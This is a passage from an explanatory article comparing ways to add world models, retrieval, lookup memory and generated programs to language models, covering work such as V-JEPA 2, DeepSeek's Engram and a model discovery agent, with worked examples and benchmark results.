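So far there is little sign of such results. LawZero's *Research* page, which isn't a complete list of its papers, includes no experiment with a trained Predictor. *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article in the magazine Be Giant, describes the system as still under construction. One obstacle is cost. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a version at the scale of frontier models would cost billions. When Wiblin asked why AI companies weren't investing in the idea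 if it could produce more capable systems, Bengio replied that they were focusing on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

The final design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues note that researchers could start by fine-tuning an existing language model on recast text with the new objective. This would take less compute. If researchers also fine-tuned a second copy on the same text in its original form, both systems would have the same architecture and initial knowledge. Any difference in accuracy or calibration would then be due to the new data format and objective, but the comparison wouldn't show whether a separate world model would do better.

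## Adding predictive models, memories and programs

Bengio's Scientist AI would change both the training data and the training goal. Other researchers keep more of the usual training method but move one job out of the main network. Some use a separate module to predict what an action will do, some keep facts in a store that the network can consult, and some let the network write a program for a computer to run.

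| Design | What moves out of the network | What stays in it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive module and planner | Predicting the effects of actions, and choosing between them | Turning images into an abstract state |
| Retrieved documents | Facts, as readable text | Reading and reasoning |
| Trained lookup table | Associations with common phrases | Judging whether an entry fits, and reasoning |
| Written program | The calculation, and the assumptions behind it | Background knowledge, and translation from ordinary language |

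### Predicting an abstract state

In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun describes a world model as a module that predicts the next state from the present state and an imagined action. A planner can use these predictions to search for actions that lead to a chosen goal. LeCun calls such a module a causal model, although a rule that predicts the next state from a state and an action can fall short of one.

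LeCun objects to predicting the world in full detail. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. A network that predicts the next frame also has to deal with details that the earlier frames don't determine, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large version at Meta by minimizing this error:

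‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here y is a video and x is the same video with some patches missing. The encoder E turns a video into lists of numbers. The predictor P takes the lists for x and markers m for the missing patches, and estimates the lists for those patches. Ē, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder, supplies the correct lists. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences.

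Suppose a ball rolls steadily past a tree, and one leaf is dark (0) or light (1) at random in each frame. A network can learn to predict the ball exactly, but any guess between 0 and 1 about the leaf will be wrong by 0.5 on average. A network that predicts pixels can't remove this error, but a JEPA can because its encoder can leave the leaf out of the representation.

The encoder could also give the same output for every video, which would make prediction trivial. LeCun calls this collapse and considers preventing it the main difficulty. In V-JEPA 2, training does not adjust Ē directly, so the network can't simply change the targets to make them easier to predict.

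Leaving out unpredictable details is risky because some of them matter. A driver can't easily predict whether a child will run into the road, but must not ignore the possibility. The basic design also predicts a single next state rather than a range of possible ones. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a version that assigns probabilities to several possible futures, but researchers have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

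### A robot arm that plans with pictures

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, without action data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. This predictor estimates the next state from earlier states and the robot's movements.

To use the system, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the picture and the current camera image into abstract states. The planner compares various movements, using the predictor to estimate where each would lead, and searches for the one that ends closest to the goal. After the robot moves, the system takes a new image and plans again.

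The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories, where it grasped unfamiliar objects and moved them to new places. Assran and colleagues had collected no training data in either laboratory and gave the system no reward or training for these tasks. But the planner needed pictures of intermediate goals, so people did part of the planning.

*From Generation to Simulation* reports that planning with abstract states takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a system that plans by generating video. At that rate, a task with 50 movements would require more than 13 minutes of planning. A policy that goes directly from an image to a movement avoids this planning. The speed comparison therefore favours abstract states over pixels, but it doesn't favour a separate world model over a single network.

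A separate predictor can also be part of a system trained end to end. *H-JEPA* (2026) distinguishes designs by how they obtain the encoder. One uses a frozen encoder from an earlier project, V-JEPA 2 trains its encoder on video and then adds an action predictor, and others train the encoder and predictor together from pixels. H-JEPA takes the last approach and stacks several world models, with the higher ones predicting over longer periods. The predictor remains separate from the planner, although one training process shapes both the representation and the predictions.

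### LeCun's company and his critics

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop these ideas. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), by early June the company had raised $1.03 billion but had about a dozen employees and no product. Researchers around LeCun had just released two preprints. One gave a formal proof about what JEPA training achieves, though its guarantees depend heavily on how developers train the system. The other presented a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle.

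In September, Michael Rabbat, an author of *V-JEPA 2* who now works at AMI Labs, said that the company was in a "research and building phase". The remark appears in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Meta's robot experiments are therefore better evidence for the design than any product AMI Labs has released.

Tech Times also quotes LeCun as saying that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions". This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar games, where it finished most levels in fewer actions than the human baseline. But those games are much simpler than a kitchen, so the result doesn't show how well Astra would predict physical events.

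LeCun's other main argument is about data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a talk in which he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Xing and colleagues examine an earlier form of this argument, which compares about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data for a four-year-old with 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text for a language model. They reply that video is highly repetitive, while text condenses what people have learned. Text also covers things that a system trained only on video would miss, including ideas no camera can record, such as justice and regret, and the results of experiments that nobody could work out by watching.

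They also reject LeCun's preference for continuous representations over discrete tokens. They prove that a sequence of tokens can distinguish any two bounded inputs that differ by more than a chosen amount, however small, and that lengthening the sequence is more efficient than enlarging the vocabulary. With ten symbols, for example, six-token sequences can distinguish a million cases, whereas a single token would need a vocabulary of a million. The theorem shows that tokens can hold enough detail, but not that a network will learn to use them well.

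Xing and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that there was little evidence that JEPAs were useful in practice, because researchers had mostly demonstrated them in toy environments. They considered V-JEPA 2 a step forward, but doubted that it would extend to tasks such as making breakfast. They were promoting their own rival design, which generates observations and includes a language model.

### Retrieving documents

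A more common addition to a language model is a collection of documents. In a typical retrieval system, one network turns each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. A search program finds the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. The system puts these passages in the prompt, and the language model answers from them. Someone can correct a fact by editing a document, without retraining the language model.

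In an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a model usually used invented facts better when they were in its prompt than when they were stored in its weights. This suggests how well retrieval can work at best, because the researchers put the right documents in the prompt themselves. A retrieval system has to find those documents, and the model has to process the extra text for every question.

The search can fail even if every document is accurate. Suppose one document states that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in Showing. A search for "Where was Russ's spouse born?" will probably find the first document but may miss the second, which mentions neither Russ nor a spouse. The system needs to read the first result and then search for Hay. Retrieval can also introduce errors when a model that would have answered correctly from memory repeats an outdated passage instead.

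### A lookup table inside the network

Unlike retrieved documents, a trained lookup memory is part of the network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University built one called Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), to spare the network from repeatedly recomputing the meaning of familiar phrases. In one language model, for instance, the first two layers represented the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" as the country of Wales. By the fourth layer it was represented as a royal title, and only the sixth layer identified Diana.

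Engram lets the network look up such phrases directly. After the words "Princess of Wales", and assuming that each word is one token, it works as follows:

1. It ignores differences such as capital letters, and takes the last two tokens ("of Wales") and the last three ("Princess of Wales").
2. For each phrase, eight fixed arithmetic rules give eight row numbers in a set of large tables. Different phrases may share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
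3. It joins the numbers stored in these rows into one list, e.
4. It calculates how well this list fits the context, and adds a weighted version of it to the network's activations.

Leaving out some rescaling, the weight in the last step is

α = σ(h · k / √d)

where h is the network's current activations, k is a version of the list e, and d is the length of h. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the number in brackets is 2, the weight is about 0.88, and if it is −2, about 0.12. The network can therefore largely ignore an entry that doesn't suit the context, such as one about the basketball player Michael Jordan in a text about someone else with the same name.

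Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only a few of its many specialized parts, called experts, for each token. To build the Engram model, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts and used the freed parameters for lookup tables. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

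| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Reasoning improved as well as recall, and the two tests closest to pure recall improved least. Cheng and colleagues think the lookups free the early layers for other work. As evidence, they report that the representations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model. More usable depth could help with problems that require several steps in one pass, which were difficult for transformers in earlier experiments.

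This is some of the best evidence for Bengio and Hu's claim that storing knowledge and reasoning compete for the same resources. But the best results came from moving only 20–25% of the spare parameters into the tables. Larger shares made the model worse at predicting text, because a table can't replace computation that depends on context.

The researchers also switched Engram off in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their former level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. The network evidently relied on Engram's tables for facts. The drop may exaggerate how many facts the tables hold, since the model had never trained without them and removing them could disrupt other steps.

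The rows Engram needs depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory with little delay. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed two smaller models by at most 2.8%. Increasing the table from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters improved most scores but lowered the programming score from 40.8 to 38.4, possibly because the larger table needed more training.

Engram separates storage from computation but doesn't provide a separate world model. Ordinary end-to-end training fills its tables, and nobody can read or correct a row as they would a statement in a document. The lookup also depends on the exact wording. "Diana" and "the first wife of King Charles" lead to different rows, so the rest of the network still has to work out that they refer to the same person.

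### From a sentence to a program

Programs are easier to inspect. In Tenenbaum's sports prototype, a language model writes a small probabilistic program for each question. The prototype builds on *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) by Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in which the language model translates the user's sentences one by one. Some sentences define the situation, others report observations, and a question becomes a query that general-purpose software answers.

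Suppose someone writes: "The museum's alarm goes off if there is smoke or if a visitor touches a painting. There is smoke on 1% of days, and someone touches a painting on 5%, independently. The alarm went off today. Was there smoke?" A language model could turn this into the following program:

```
smoke = true with probability 0.01
touch = true with probability 0.05
alarm = smoke or touch
observe alarm
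query smoke
```

The alarm stays silent on 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of days and goes off on the other 5.95%. When it goes off, the probability of smoke is therefore 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. If the user adds that the smoke detector has no battery, the language model only has to change the third line to "alarm = touch". The alarm is then no evidence of smoke, so the probability falls to 1%.

The program is a small causal model that a person can read and test. But the software will also run a wrong program. If the language model writes "smoke and touch" by mistake, the alarm can go off only when there is smoke, so the software will report a 100% probability of smoke when the alarm goes off. The calculation itself is correct, so the user won't be warned of the mistake unless someone checks the program.

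### Programs that compete to explain experiments

In science, the right program is usually unknown. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that uses experiments to choose between several candidate programs. A language model proposes equations, and ordinary software adjusts their constants to fit the data and gives each equation a probability. The system then selects an experiment for which the equations predict different results. If no equation fits the data well, the language model proposes new ones.

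Murphy tested the system on simulated chemical reactions, diabetes patients and neurons. In the diabetes test, the system observed how a patient's glucose responded to meals and insulin in six trials, four of which it had designed. It then had to predict the effects of new combinations. One of its models included hidden variables for the delays in insulin's effect and in the sensor.

Murphy compared these programs with direct forecasts by the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In one version, the model received exactly the data the full system had collected, so the choice of experiments could not explain any difference. The programs predicted new interventions more accurately in all three domains.

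The comparison does not control for computing power, and the programs required a lot of numerical fitting that the direct forecasts did not. Murphy also notes that direct prediction has beaten written programs on some ARC-AGI puzzles. But real experiments often cost far more than computing time, and when they do, needing fewer of them is a considerable advantage.

The system sometimes chose a wrong law. In one simulated reaction, the rate kept rising as the concentration C increased, in proportion to Cᵅ. After 15 experiments, the system preferred a formula in which the rate eventually levels off:

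rate = kECⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ)

Here E is the amount of enzyme, and k, K and n are constants. When C is much smaller than K, the denominator is nearly constant, so this formula also behaves like a power of C. The two laws' predictions can be similar at low concentrations but very different at high ones. The system's error was 0.115, above the benchmark's limit of 0.05, while a rival method had an error of 0.018.

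Choosing the wrong kind of program can be even worse. For one simulated neuron with random fluctuations, programs that included randomness had an error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for programs that did not. Murphy doesn't claim that accurate predictions prove a program captures the true causes, because different hidden mechanisms can respond the same way to every intervention in a test.

### Leaving the calculation to causal software

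A language model can also pass a causal question to software such as the open-source library DoWhy. The language model writes a causal diagram and specifies the treatment and outcome. The software checks whether the diagram and the available data are enough to determine the effect and, if so, estimates it.

In the hospital where doctors mostly treated severely ill patients, a correct diagram has arrows from severity to both treatment and recovery. The software would then compare patients of similar severity and find that the treatment raises recovery by 15 percentage points. If the language model omitted the arrow from severity to treatment, the software would assume the two groups were comparable. It would subtract 70% from 58% and report that the treatment lowers recovery by 12 points.

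If the diagram is correct but the hospital never recorded severity, the software can report that the data don't determine the effect. This could be its most useful contribution, because the language models that Leban and colleagues tested often missed such cases. The software can find these cases with fixed rules, but it can't check whether the diagram is correct, and a real hospital's records don't come with a story that lists all the causes.

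### One network that also predicts results

Each of these additions needs a connection to the main network, and many of the new errors occur at that connection. For example, a search may find the wrong passage, or a translation may change "or" to "and". A single network that learns to predict the results of actions would avoid these errors.

Zhu's alternating record of observations and actions shows how one network can learn both a policy and a transition rule. The same record can also teach it to infer which action produced a known result, because the joint probability of an action and its result can be split in two ways:

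p(action | history) × p(result | history, action) = p(result | history) × p(action | history, result)

The left side contains the policy and the transition rule, and the last factor on the right is used to infer the action. Ordinary text has similar examples. "She pushed the door and it opened" gives the action first, while "the door was open because she had pushed it" gives the result first.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a large-scale attempt to combine many kinds of prediction in one network. It works with text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The company reports that it reconstructs scenes better than specialized models and improves with more training compute. It also generates images, which LeCun considers the wrong target. But Atlas mainly predicts how a scene will look from a new viewpoint, which is easier than predicting what will happen when a robot pushes something.

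A single network may also miss its own mistakes when it checks its plans. If it has wrongly learned that a door opens outward, it may both recommend pushing the door and predict that this will work. A separate predictor trained on the same records could make the same mistake, but people can test it, retrain it or replace it without changing the policy.

Murphy's experiments leave open which arrangement is better, because GPT-5.6 Luna wasn't specially trained to predict the simulated patients or neurons. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also leave this open, since the model played efficiently without a separate simulator but built one when it could write code.
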